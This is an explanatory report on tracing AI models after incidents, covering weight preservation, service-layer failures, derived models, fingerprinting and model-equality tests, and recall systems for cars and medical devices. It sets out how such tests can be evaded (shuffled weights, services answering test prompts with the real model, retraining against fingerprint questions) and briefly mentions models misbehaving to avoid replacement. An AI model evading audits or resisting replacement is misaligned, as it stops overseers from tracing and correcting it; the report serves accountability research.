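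OpenAI may still have every version of GPT-4o, since retiring a model doesn't have to mean deleting it. But OpenAI (2026) announced the retirement without mentioning what would happen to the weights. Campaigners who miss the model have asked the company to promise at least not to delete the weights, and it had not answered by 11 October, 量子位 reported. US courts generally expect companies to keep relevant evidence once they can foresee a lawsuit, which should help the families who have already sued, but is less help to someone whose injury comes to light years later.

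Courts can also order a company to keep specific records. In May 2025 a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve everything ChatGPT wrote, and a second judge upheld the order in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). The order did not cover the model weights that produced ChatGPT's answers. The duty to preserve those answers ended in October under an agreement with the news publishers suing OpenAI, according to Mealey's *OpenAI, News Plaintiffs Reach Agreement Ending ChatGPT Output Preservation* (2025). Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the publishers have since accused OpenAI of deleting conversation logs.

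Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in committing to preserve its models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to keep the weights of all models it releases publicly or uses heavily in-house for at least as long as the company exists. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but still offers it to paying users. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company has not promised to keep every retired model available.

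The promise would be only partly useful to an investigator. Anthropic's reasons for it are users' attachment to particular models, research, the models' possible welfare, and the risk that a model will misbehave to avoid replacement; they don't include investigating harm. The promise gives outsiders no right to run tests, and it doesn't cover the system prompts, filters and tools that ran with each version. It also lasts only as long as the company, so it might not bind a buyer in a bankruptcy sale like Character.AI's.

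There are reasons not to keep every model. Thieves can steal stored weights, and keeping a copy of a model that its developer shut down because it was dangerous could be reckless. But that argument applies to very few models, and hardly to a chatbot that gave bad advice about painkillers.

### Same weights, different instructions

Keeping a model's weights won't explain a failure caused by another part of the service. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the Grok team blamed an update to the code around the chatbot, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. In a statement quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the team said the update was active for 16 hours and was "independent of the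 underlying language model".

If that account is right, a record that lists only the model would lead readers to suspect other products that use the same weights. Replacing the model would also appear to solve the problem, even if the faulty code were still running. But the weights produced the posts, and another model might have refused to write them under the same instructions. The incident should therefore be recorded primarily under the service, with the weights listed as a component to test.

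Most such changes are far less dramatic. In spring 2026, users complained that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes to the tool.

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning | 4 March–7 April | Users found the tool less intelligent |
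| A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March–10 April | The tool became forgetful and repetitive |
| A new line in the system prompt limited the length of replies | 16–20 April | Scores on one test fell by 3% |

Customers who used the same models directly through the API were unaffected. The overlapping changes reached different users at different times, which made the pattern hard to recognise. InfoQ (2026) noted that Anthropic's staff were also using different builds of the tool from the public one. In an independent audit of 6,852 saved session files, Stella Laurenzo found that Claude had begun to edit code sooner and research it less. Users can detect a change in behaviour from such files, but establishing the cause required the company's own records. OpenAI also changes such settings, and says in its release notes that it will continue to adjust how long its models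 think.

### When a derived model keeps the old history

A parent model's incidents should count against a derived model only if the derived model inherited the fault. Often nobody knows at first whether it did, so an incident database needs a starting assumption for each kind of change.

| Change | What happens | Starting assumption | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | The weights stay the same | Same model, different service | The fault appears only under one prompt |
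| Compression | Software stores the weights less precisely, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware | Same model for incident purposes | The fault appears or disappears with compression |
| Fine-tuning | A developer continues training on new examples | New model that may have all its parent's faults | The new training removed the fault |
| Merging | Software combines the weights of several models | New model that may have any parent's faults | The fault is missing from the merged model |
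| Distillation | A new model learns from another model's answers | New model, with the other model's faults only as leads to check | Both models make the same unusual error |

Suppose Fennick fine-tunes the February version of Wren on pharmacy leaflets. An investigator asks Wren, Fennick's model and an unrelated model the blood-thinner question 200 times each and counts the dangerous answers. Four possible results show how to read such a test.

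| Wren | Fennick's model | Unrelated model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 1 | Fennick's model inherited the fault |
| 1 | 18 | 1 | Fennick's training introduced it |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | Fennick's training removed it |
| 20 | 18 | 19 | The fault is common, so it says little about inheritance |

The unrelated model matters because many developers train on the same web pages, so their models can pick up the same mistake independently. The third result would rule out this one fault in Fennick's model, but not the other problems in Wren's history.

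It seems fair to start by presuming that a model's faults pass to its descendants, but to require evidence before blaming the parent for a descendant's fault. If any retraining gave a model a clean record, a developer could erase a bad history with an hour of fine-tuning. But if every incident involving a descendant counted against the original model, Moonshot would be blamed for whatever strangers did with Kimi's weights, including deliberately removing its safeguards.

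The developer of the derived model is usually best placed to provide that evidence, because it has had both sets of weights. The EU's product liability rules likewise leave it to the company that modified a product to show that its changes did not cause the harm. AI laws also set thresholds for when a modified model becomes someone else's responsibility, but a model can cross such a threshold and still have a fault it inherited from its parent.

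The amount of evidence needed depends on what someone wants to do with it. A suspicion that Fennick's model shares Wren's fault is enough to justify warning Fennick and asking for a test. Making Marlow pay for an injury that Fennick's model caused should require much more evidence.

Distillation is the hardest case because the two models need not share any weights. A model trained on another's answers can learn its bad drug advice without learning when to refuse. Anthropic warns that illicit distillation can copy a leading model's abilities without equally strong safeguards, so the copy may have the original's faults as well as new ones. A company that distilled a competitor's model without permission is unlikely to disclose it. Technical tests may not reveal the copying either, since a close enough copy could in principle pass both tests that Zhang and colleagues used on the resellers.

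## Technical tests of whether two models are the same

Suppose Marlow says that Heron is a new model, and an injured customer says it is Wren under another name. How much a technical test can help settle the dispute depends on what access the tester has. Two people with copies of the model files can check in minutes whether the files are identical. Someone who can only question the model through a website has to infer which model it is from its answers, and may find a false match or miss a real one.

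### Matching files with hashes and signatures

The simplest test compares hashes. If Marlow has published the hash of the February version of Wren, anyone with the Heron file can compute its hash and compare the two, without needing Marlow's copy. A match under SHA-256, a common hashing method, means the files are identical for all practical purposes, because nobody knows how to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

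A hash mismatch reveals very little about how different two models are. Changing one bit of a file changes about half the bits of its hash, so a nearly identical model's hash is no closer to the original's than an unrelated file's would be. Saving the same weights in another file format, or adding a comment to the file, also produces a new hash, even though the model is unchanged. A developer can avoid some of these mismatches by hashing the weights themselves in a fixed order, but a single step of further training would still change the hash. Anyone who wants to hide that Heron is Wren can therefore defeat a hash check with almost no effort.

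A *digital signature* ties a file to whoever holds a secret key. Marlow computes the file's hash and signs it with the secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the keyholder signed exactly this file. Signatures would help with the abandoned addresses on Hugging Face, since a stranger who takes over Marlow's old address can't sign files as Marlow.

But a signature doesn't prove that the signer trained the model, because anyone can sign a copy of someone else's weights. It also doesn't show that the model is safe, or who controls the key today. A thief may have copied the key, or a buyer may have acquired it with the business. A signature covers only the file, so Marlow could publish a signed version of Wren and run a different version on its servers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that secure hardware could prove which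 model is running, but the provider would have to adopt it.

### Comparing the weights

A tester who has both models' weights can look for signs that one was derived from the other. Ordinary fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so the obvious method is to compare them number by number. But someone who copies a model can easily defeat this test by reordering the weights in a way that leaves the model's answers unchanged. Similarly, 3a + 5b gives the same result as 5b + 3a, although the list of multipliers has changed from (3, 5) to (5, 3).

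Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, compare quantities that survive this kind of disguise. They use two tables of weights, Q and K, which help a language model decide which earlier words matter for the next one. Suppose a copier shuffles the rows of both tables with a reordering P, mixes the columns of Q with a table C, and mixes those of K in the opposite way so that the model still works. Multiplying the disguised tables together gives:

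(PQC)(PKC⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = P(QKᵀ)Pᵀ

C cancels out, and the remaining shuffle, P, doesn't change the product's *singular values*, a list of numbers describing how strongly a table stretches what it multiplies. The method takes the 256 largest singular values from each of the model's first eight layers, adds a second list that resists the same disguises, and sums the differences between the two models.

In the main experiment, models derived from Llama2-7B or Qwen2.5-7B were at a distance of less than 21 from their parent, and unrelated models were more than 34 away. With a cut-off of 24, the method classified 99.6% of cases correctly on a benchmark of 65 models from seven families. The researchers chose that cut-off because it did best on this benchmark, so the figure slightly overstates the method's accuracy, although accuracy stayed above 99% with cut-offs from 22 to 26. A version of Llama2-7B cut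 down from 7 billion parameters to 1.3 billion was harder to classify. Its distance was 23.25, just low enough to count as related.

The method also linked three "distilled" models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to the Qwen and Llama models whose weights they had started from. It did not link them to the DeepSeek model whose answers they were trained on, and a comparison of weights has no obvious way to detect that kind of relationship.

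### When independent models look alike inside

A tester can give both models the same texts and compare their *internal representations* (the lists of numbers that each layer computes from them) instead of their weights. REEF, an earlier leading method, does this with 200 texts and gives a similarity score from 0 to 1, with a usual cut-off of 0.5. Zhang, Xu and Zheng used REEF to compare Llama2-7B with seven unrelated models on five sets of texts, and found that it could wrongly flag independent models as related, depending on the texts.

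| Texts | Range of scores | Unrelated models at 0.5 or above |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite false beliefs) | 0.19–0.24 | 0 of 7 |
| ConfAIde (privacy) | 0.23–0.27 | 0 of 7 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 0.43–0.52 | 2 of 7 |
| ToxiGen (hate speech) | 0.47–0.64 | 6 of 7 |
| SST2 (film reviews) | 0.59–0.68 | 7 of 7 |

A company that wanted to accuse a rival of copying its model could therefore produce a match by choosing film reviews as the test texts. Zhang, Xu and Zheng also attacked another method, HuRef, by searching for an input that raised the measured similarity of two unrelated models from 28% to 95%. In a real dispute, a neutral party should choose the test texts before either side sees a score.

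Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, got an even worse result for REEF, which wrongly linked all 672 unrelated pairs in their test at the 0.5 cut-off. The two studies used different models, and their REEF scores on TruthfulQA are far apart, so pooling the numbers would be a mistake. But Tang and colleagues convincingly explain why such errors happen. REEF's formula exaggerates similarity when the texts are few and the lists of numbers are long. With 200 samples of 8,192 random numbers each, it gave a similarity of 0.976 between two sets of noise, while a corrected formula gave 0.001.

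The correction did not fix the method, because seven unrelated trained models still averaged 0.69. When the researchers replaced those models' weights with random numbers, the average fell to 0.46. Models trained on similar text for similar tasks seem to develop similar internals, so a high score does not necessarily mean common descent. Tang and colleagues instead propose measuring how much each layer changes the representation. Their method, TrFP, correctly classified all 98 related pairs and all 672 unrelated pairs.

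Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, use a narrower trace, left by training a model to refuse dangerous requests. They run about 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts through the model, average its representations for each group, and subtract one average from the other to get a direction called the *refusal vector*. Two models whose vectors have the same direction get a similarity score of 1, and unrelated models scored close to 0.

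The method matched all 76 derived models in the main test to the right one of six base families. Those models were compressed, fine-tuned or merged, which are the easier cases. A pruned descendant of Llama 3.1, with part of its weights removed, scored only 0.29 to 0.34 against other descendants. Scores for two models with their safety training removed fell to about 0.5, still well above those for unrelated models. A drop like that can be useful evidence of tampering.

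REEF also matched every model to the right family in Xu and Sheng's comparison of methods, which used 48 derived models. But the test only required picking the closest of six known families, which is easier than deciding whether a model belongs to any of them. An accusation of copying requires the harder decision, so this result doesn't resolve the problem of false alarms described above.

### Testing a service by its answers

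Most customers and investigators can only send questions and read the replies. Cai and colleagues found that when asked what they are, models usually give answers that identify little more than their family and developer. Direct questions about size or compression got correct answers less than 5% of the time. An instruction hidden in the system prompt, telling the model to claim to be Llama, also misled the test. Writing style doesn't help much with close copies either. Programs trained to recognise it did no better than chance at telling a model from a compressed version of itself.

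Better tests come in two kinds that need opposite qualities (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*). A *model-equality test* checks whether a service runs exactly the model it advertises, so it should detect any change. A *model fingerprint* is a pattern in a model's weights or answers that identifies it or its descendants. It should persist when the model is changed, so a tester who uses one to check for silent updates will miss most of them.

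Zhu and colleagues test whether a service is running a particular model by ranking its answers against those from a genuine copy. For each prompt, the tester gets one answer from the service and many from the genuine copy, then ranks them all by how predictable their wording is under the genuine model. If the service runs the same model in the same way, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. If its answers keep falling near one end, either the model or the way it is run is different.

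Honest services also differ, because they choose their own settings and system prompts, often without saying so. A strict test may therefore flag them all. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) designed a test that allows for these differences. The tester needs a copy of the advertised model's weights and proceeds as follows.

1. Send the service 200 ordinary prompts and keep one answer to each.
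2. Run the genuine model on each answer and note how surprising it finds every word (strictly, every token, which may be part of a word). The surprise is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave that word. A word with a 50% chance scores 0.69, and one with a 1% chance scores 4.61.
3. Compare the total with what the model would expect of its own writing: z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation. If an answer has a total of 51 where the model expected 30, with a standard deviation of 6, then z = 3.5.
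4. Repeat the scoring at 151 values of *temperature*, a setting that controls how readily a model picks unlikely words. Keep the value at which the 200 scores add up closest to zero. Unusual but honest settings tend to shift all the answers together, and this step removes most of that shift.
5. Count the answers that still score above 3.
6. Flag the service if the count is higher than honest use would explain. To find this limit, generate answers from the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate settings, see how high the count goes in 95% of simulated honest tests for each, and take the highest figure.

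For long answers from the open model Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was 5. Suppose a reseller secretly sends one request in ten to a cheaper model, so that about 20 of the 200 answers come from it. The test flags the service if nine of those 20 score above 3, but the reseller passes if the cheaper model writes so much like the real one that only four do.

Mei and colleagues collected 143,955 responses and checked the test on 26 services that appeared honest based on their documentation and a short probe. The false-alarm rate was at most 0.069 for each service. To measure detection, they mixed answers from other models into genuine ones. The table gives the chance of catching a 10% substitution with 200 requests.

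| Advertised model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, run by another company | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, run by its developer | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a related model | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 1.00 | 1.00 |
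| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a related model | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The chance was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 settings. This is a good result for a test that takes a few minutes of computing and costs under 16 cents in requests, especially since two earlier tests, including the ranking method, detected nothing when Mei and colleagues adjusted them to tolerate the same honest variation. But the three failures all involve the previous release of the same model. This is an awkward gap for accountability, because an investigator of the pharmacy case would want to know whether "wren-latest" was still the February version or a slightly newer one.

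A flag can have causes other than different weights. One service openly adds its own system prompt to every conversation, and the test flagged it 79% of the time with short answers and 99% with long ones.

This test requires access to the model's weights. Wren's are secret, so the pharmacy's customer could not run it, but Marlow or an inspector with access could. The test might also work on old answers, if Fennick's log held enough of them with their full prompts and Marlow had kept the February weights.

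### Looking for a model's descendants

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, build a fingerprint called LLMPrint from a set of prompts. Each prompt asks the model for a random word and ends in a string of text that a program has tuned until the original model is slightly more likely to answer with one word of a randomly chosen pair than the other, such as "lamp" rather than "river". A descendant may keep most of these tendencies, while an unrelated model is unlikely to share a long list of them. The team tested five base models against 463 models with further training and 230 compressed ones, and reported high detection rates with almost no false matches. Most of the descendants that LLMPrint missed had also lost a lot of general ability.

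The result has not carried over well to a different set of models. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) ran LLMPrint on 770 pairs drawn from 56 models, and it scored 0.516, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score may be low partly because some prompts reached the original and the suspect in different formats, but LLMPrint scored only 0.615 on the originals for which both models received prompts in the chat format. Zhang, Safronov and Martin developed a rival method, so an independent repeat would be useful.

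Their own method, Stemma, checks whether a suspect model repeats the original model's wrong answers, much as a teacher might catch copying. It starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions and keeps 40 that the original gets wrong. The original must choose the same wrong answer confidently, whatever the order of the options, and an unrelated model must seldom choose it. The tester then asks the suspect the 40 questions. In one example, a close relative of Qwen-2.5-7B repeated 39 of its 40 wrong answers, while an unrelated model repeated 10.

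Stemma caught 87.8% of the 98 related pairs among the 770 tested when set to flag 1% of the unrelated pairs. It caught 93.5% in a second test that varied system prompts and other settings. However, nobody in these tests was trying to avoid detection. The questions come from a public exam set, and a developer who knew that could retrain a model to answer them differently.

Both methods compare one suspect with one possible parent, but an investigator may have dozens of candidates. At a 1% false-match rate, comparing a model with 50 unrelated ones gives about a 40% chance of at least one false match (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), if the errors are independent. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, found that false matches accumulated this way for several existing methods.

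They judge the candidates together instead. Their test checks whether any candidate is closer to the suspect than chance would explain. If so, it moves the closest one to a list of likely ancestors and repeats the check on the rest until none stands out. Given enough prompts, the theory guarantees with a chosen probability, such as 95%, that the list will contain every true ancestor among the candidates.

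Qiu and colleagues tested this on 455 models of up to 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the list included both 96% of the time and averaged 2.1 models. The guarantee covers only missed ancestors, so the list may still include models that aren't ancestors. The method also can't identify the real parent if it was never among the candidates.

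### Why a match can still be probably wrong

Suppose a regulator tests all 10,000 models in a register, and 100 of them are undeclared derivatives of somebody else's model. The test catches 95% of these derivatives and wrongly flags 5% of the other models.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared derivatives | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other models | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

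The regulator gets 590 matches, but only 95 of them, or 16%, are real. The test isn't especially bad, but even a small error rate across thousands of unrelated models produces more false matches than real ones. Matching company names has the same problem. Cutting the false-positive rate to 1% would still leave 99 false matches and 95 real ones.

A match is much more likely to be right if there was already a reason for suspicion. Suppose the regulator instead tests 100 models in which users have found traces of another developer's work, as Cursor's users did with Kimi, and half of them are derivatives. The test would produce about 48 true matches and two or three false ones, so a match would be about 95% likely to be right.

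A second test with the same error rates would also help. If its mistakes were independent of the first test's, running it on the 590 flagged models would leave about 90 true matches and 25 false ones. But the two tests may well make the same mistakes, for instance when an unrelated developer trained a model on much the same data. The arithmetic supports Zhang, Safronov and Martin's view that nobody should use a Stemma score as the sole basis for attribution or enforcement.

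### What defeats each method

| Method | What can defeat or mislead it |
|---|---|
| Hash | Any change to the file, including one that doesn't affect the model |
| Signature | A stolen or transferred key; an unsigned copy |
| Comparing weights | Reordering, for simple comparisons; for better ones, very heavy pruning or a merger that uses only a little of the parent |
| Comparing representations | Similar training data; test texts that one side has picked |
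| Refusal vectors | Pruning, distillation or removal of safety training |
| Model-equality tests | A very similar substitute; rare substitution; a service that recognises test prompts and answers only those with the real model |
| Fingerprint prompts | Retraining aimed at the test questions; filters that block or alter odd prompts |

Most of these evasions have drawbacks for whoever tries them. When Zhang, Xu and Zheng tried to retrain Llama2-7B to escape recognition, the model became nearly useless while their method could still recognise it. Blocking test prompts has smaller drawbacks, which is one reason why a tester with legal access to the weights is in a much stronger position than one who must rely on the model's answers.

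### Questions that a test can't answer

Even a correct match leaves most of the argument about responsibility open, because it doesn't show where either model came from. If Heron and Wren match, either may come from the other, or both may come from a third model that neither company has mentioned. Release dates and training records can settle this, as can a hash published at the time.

Technical tests also can't establish whether a developer had permission to use another model. Composer 2 came from Kimi K2.5, but whether Cursor was entitled to use Kimi in that way depends on the licence. Tests can't establish who owns a model either, because selling the weights doesn't change the file.

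A test of a live service in June also can't show what was running on 3 March unless dated records connect the two. A shared ancestor doesn't prove that two models share a fault, which takes a side-by-side test of the dangerous question itself, like the one on Fennick's model. Finding out whether Marlow already knew about the fault when it released Heron requires checking its emails and complaint files.

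## How product recalls trace a defect

Each vehicle gets its own code at the factory, and the carmaker records which parts went into it. In a recall, the carmaker uses those records to find the affected vehicles, rarely needing forensic tests, and uses public registration records to find their current owners. Medical devices and some medicines also carry codes, but people who report injuries often leave them out.

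### From a complaint to a repair

Suppose a driver in Ohio complains to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, that the power steering in her hatchback failed on a highway. She bought the car second-hand and has never dealt with its maker. Her complaint includes the car's *vehicle identification number* (VIN), a 17-character code on the dashboard and the door frame.

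The first three characters of a vehicle identification number normally identify the maker, and the next five describe the vehicle. The tenth gives the model year, the eleventh the factory, and the last six the car's place in the production sequence, according to J. J. Keller, which publishes guides to transport rules. The ninth is a check digit, which a program calculates by turning every letter into a number, multiplying each value by a fixed weight, adding the results and dividing by 11. The remainder is the check digit, with X for 10. Mistyping one digit as another always produces a mismatch, so a computer can reject the code before anyone looks up the wrong car.

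Several similar complaints may lead NHTSA to investigate, or the maker may conclude on its own that there is a defect. Suppose the maker discovers that one supplier's steering sensors fail early, and that the maker's factory fitted them from 4 March to 19 June 2020. It has five working days to file a defect report. The report describes the affected cars by model, year and production dates, and explains why similar cars are not included. The maker then matches its list of affected VINs, perhaps 10,000 of them, against state registration records to get the current owners' addresses.

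The Ohio driver should get a letter within 60 days of the defect report, according to NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025). If the repair isn't ready by then, the maker has to send a second letter when it is. The repair is free. The maker reports its progress to NHTSA every quarter for two years, then once a year for three years.

A carmaker can keep a recall narrow only if it knows which cars received the faulty part. In 2014, General Motors recalled cars for an ignition switch it had redesigned without changing the part number. It had sold about 95,000 of the old switches as spare parts and could not tell which newer cars had received one, so it recalled another 824,000 vehicles in the United States.

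### What the number survives

A vehicle identification number (VIN) stays with a car through every sale. *General requirements* (2014), in the Code of Federal Regulations, also requires a company that alters a car before its first sale to keep the original maker's VIN. When one company builds a chassis and another turns it into an ambulance, the chassis maker assigns the VIN. A similar rule for AI would have required Cursor to publish Kimi's identifying code with Composer 2 from the first day.

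A recall can also reach cars whose brand no longer exists. General Motors had closed Pontiac years before it recalled Pontiac cars for the ignition switch, and their owners did not need to know who was now responsible for the brand. According to J. J. Keller, no two vehicles built within 60 years of each other may have the same VIN. The rule previously required only 30 years, and NHTSA (2008) had to rearrange the VIN because manufacturer identifiers were running short.

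### How many cars get repaired

NHTSA measures a recall's success with a completion rate:

Completion rate = vehicles repaired ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable) × 100

Cars that the maker inspected and found to need no repair count as repaired. Suppose the maker of the hatchback has repaired 5,800 of the 10,000 cars, while 300 have been scrapped or exported and 700 letters have come back undelivered. If the maker subtracts only the 300 from the total, the repair rate is 59.8%. If it also subtracts the 700 cars whose owners it couldn't reach, the rate rises to 64.4% with the same number of cars repaired. NHTSA cannot independently verify the numbers that makers report.

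For recalls issued from 2018 to 2022, the major carmakers' completion rates averaged 62.1% after five quarters of repairs. Rates were lower for older cars and where owners had to wait for parts. Repairs continue after five quarters because, according to NHTSA, recalls do not "end" or "expire". Digital Dealer's *Recalls Were Up in 2025, but So Were Completed Repairs* (2026) cites figures from Recall Masters, a company that sells recall services, showing that long-term completion stalls between 75% and 87%. A large minority of defective cars therefore stay on the road for more than a year, even with a code on every car and a government list of owners.

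### A code for the model and a code for the batch

Medical devices need a different kind of code because a hospital may use thousands of identical items and throw most of them away. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced the *Unique Device Identifier* (UDI) in its *Unique Device Identification System* rule (2013). The UDI has two parts. The *device identifier* identifies the labeller (usually the manufacturer) and the version or model. The *production identifier* gives details such as the batch, serial number, expiry date or date of manufacture, if these appear on the label.

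If a pump maker discovers that one week's production has cracked valves, the production identifier lets hospitals remove that batch and keep using the others. If the design is faulty, the device identifier covers every batch. eCFR's *Unique Device Identification* also sets out when a product needs a new code.

| Change | What happens to the code |
|---|---|
| The maker changes the product enough to create a new version or model | New device identifier |
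| The maker produces another batch of the same model | Same device identifier, new batch number |
| The maker releases new software within the same model | Same device identifier, new software version in the production identifier |
| Another company relabels the product as its own | New device identifier; that company must keep a record linking it to the old one |
| A distributor only adds its name and contact details | No change |
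| The maker discontinues the model | Nobody may give its device identifier to another product |

The row on relabelling covers the problem of Wren and Heron. A company may sell the same product under a new name, but it must be able to show which product that was before. A labeller that replaces one device identifier with another must also report the old one to the FDA's database.

The rule for new versions is looser. It defines a version or model as all devices with the same specifications, performance, size and composition "within limits set by the labeler", so a labeler that sets wide limits can make many changes without assigning a new device identifier.

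For software, the production identifier partly makes up for this. The definition of a batch includes the software version, so two versions with the same device identifier belong to different batches. Medical software that customers download has no packaging to print a code on, so it must show its UDI and version number when it starts or through a menu command such as "About".

Even a complete unique device identifier (UDI) leaves out some of what affects a device's behaviour. In 2014, the FDA's Bill Maisel told a cardiology meeting that the UDI would not include the settings programmed into a patient's heart device (McCarty, *UDI not a panacea for adverse event reporting snags*, 2014). Similarly, a model's version number does not cover the system prompt and filters of a chatbot that uses the model.

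### How often the code is missing

US rules have required UDIs in reports of deaths and injuries since 2014, according to AHRMM's *UDI and Adverse Event Reporting Advisory*. Not all reports include one, and the FDA's *Device Adverse Event Overview* warns that the UDI data is not validated. The public sees only a redacted version of the UDI. Tomes, who owns a company that analyses device reports, urged the FDA to stop redacting it and to require one on every report, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals.

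Hospitals often lack a product's unique device identifier (UDI) when they write a report. Health care providers and insurers rarely enter UDIs in patients' records or claims, citing the administrative burden, according to ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, reporting on a 2024 GAO audit. In South Korea, *Research on the construction of a digital medical consumables asset management system* found that only 32.62% of 42,171 insurance claim codes had any registered UDI. There were on average 53 UDIs per claim code, so even a matching bill would seldom show which product a patient received.

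Better figures exist for biological medicines, which come from living cells or other biological sources and can vary from batch to batch. *Identifiability of Biologicals in Adverse Drug Reaction Reports* (Vermeer, Giezen and colleagues, 2019) examined 49,003 European reports from 2011 to mid-2016, which named 52,591 medicines as suspected causes. The researchers could identify the product in 96.7% of cases but the batch in only 20.5%.

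Human immunoglobulins, which come from donated blood plasma, raise the overall batch figure. Reports on them included a batch number 69.3% of the time, while the rate for the other nine groups together works out at about 10%. Hospitals have long tracked blood products by batch, which probably explains the difference and suggests that the rates elsewhere are low because of habit and equipment. A legal duty alone seems to achieve less. EU legislation on tracing biological medicines took effect in 2012, but the share of cases with a batch number fell from 29.3% in 2011 to 23.5% in the first half of 2016.

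Vermeer and colleagues list several reasons for the gaps. Pharmacies and clinics don't always record the batch, the person reporting may not have access to the record, and some people don't know they should include it. Patients named the product slightly more often than health professionals did (99.3% against 95.8%), perhaps because they still had the package.

British reports were less complete than European ones. Of 6,108 British reports on biological medicines from 2009 to 2017, only 15% had an identifiable batch number and 38% an identifiable product name, The Pharmaceutical Journal reported. The same research, by Klein and colleagues (2020), found that UK hospitals usually recorded the brand, so much of the information existed but was lost before it reached the regulator. The gap between 38% and the European figure of 96.7% for product names is harder to explain, though the two studies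 covered different medicines and may have had different standards for a usable name.

If a report on a medical AI device omits the version number, the maker can use the date of the event to look up which software was running that day. But these reports often lack the date. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found no event date in 32% of 943 US reports on devices with AI functions, compared with 21.9% for devices in general. Two products accounted for most of the 943 reports, so the 32% figure may reflect the reporting habits of a few companies.

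Researchers without a reliable code search by name instead. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* describes retrieving injury reports by manufacturer and device name. The FDA received 2,888,001 device records for 2025 alone, far too many to match by hand.

### Recalls of software

Software defects led to 119 US vehicle recalls in 2025, covering 8.19 million vehicles, according to Digital Dealer. Carmakers can fix many of these defects with an over-the-air update, which sends new software to the car wirelessly. The owner doesn't have to visit a garage, and the carmaker's servers can record which cars have installed the update.

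NHTSA began investigating Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in August 2021, after several Teslas using driver assistance had hit stopped emergency vehicles. It concluded that the system did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla disagreed, but in December 2023 it recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States. It began sending out a software update with more warnings and checks at about the time it filed the defect report. Tesla still had to write to owners, even though many cars would have the update before the letter arrived.

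An update can be installed quickly without fixing the problem. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a second investigation, into whether the update worked, because cars that had received it were still crashing. Part of the remedy also required owners to opt in, and drivers could easily reverse it, so a car could count as repaired while running without that part. When NHTSA decides which recalls to monitor closely, it now classes any recall with an over-the-air remedy as "high risk", as it does recalls of airbags and school buses.

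A VIN identifies the car that crashed, but it stays the same after a software update, so an investigator also needs to know which software the car was running. Since 2021 NHTSA has required carmakers to report certain crashes involving driver assistance, and the report form has a field for the system's version. But a company can ask NHTSA to withhold the version from the public as confidential business information, and Tesla did so for years. Outside researchers therefore could not use the published reports to compare crashes before and after an update, though NHTSA could.

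The commercial argument for this secrecy is that version numbers linked to crashes could help a competitor see what a company was changing and how well it worked. This argument is weak for a version the company has already recalled, because the defect report is public and the driver can usually read the version number on the car's screen.

### When the maker is sold or fails

When a carmaker's shares are sold, the company keeps its recall duties. In an asset sale, the buyer may have to agree to take them on, as New GM did for Old GM's cars. Under US law, a carmaker's duty to recall and repair continues when it files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy and has priority as a claim by the federal government. This protects car owners better than ordinary creditors, but only while the company has money left.

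The electric-car maker Fisker filed for bankruptcy in June 2024 with several recalls unfinished. It told owners that they would have to pay for labour on some repairs, then reversed this. A leasing company that had agreed to buy Fisker's remaining cars learned late in the process that Fisker could not move the cars' data to the buyer's server. Over-the-air repairs work only while somebody runs the servers that send them, so selling the cars or the brand without those servers can leave a defect with no practical remedy.

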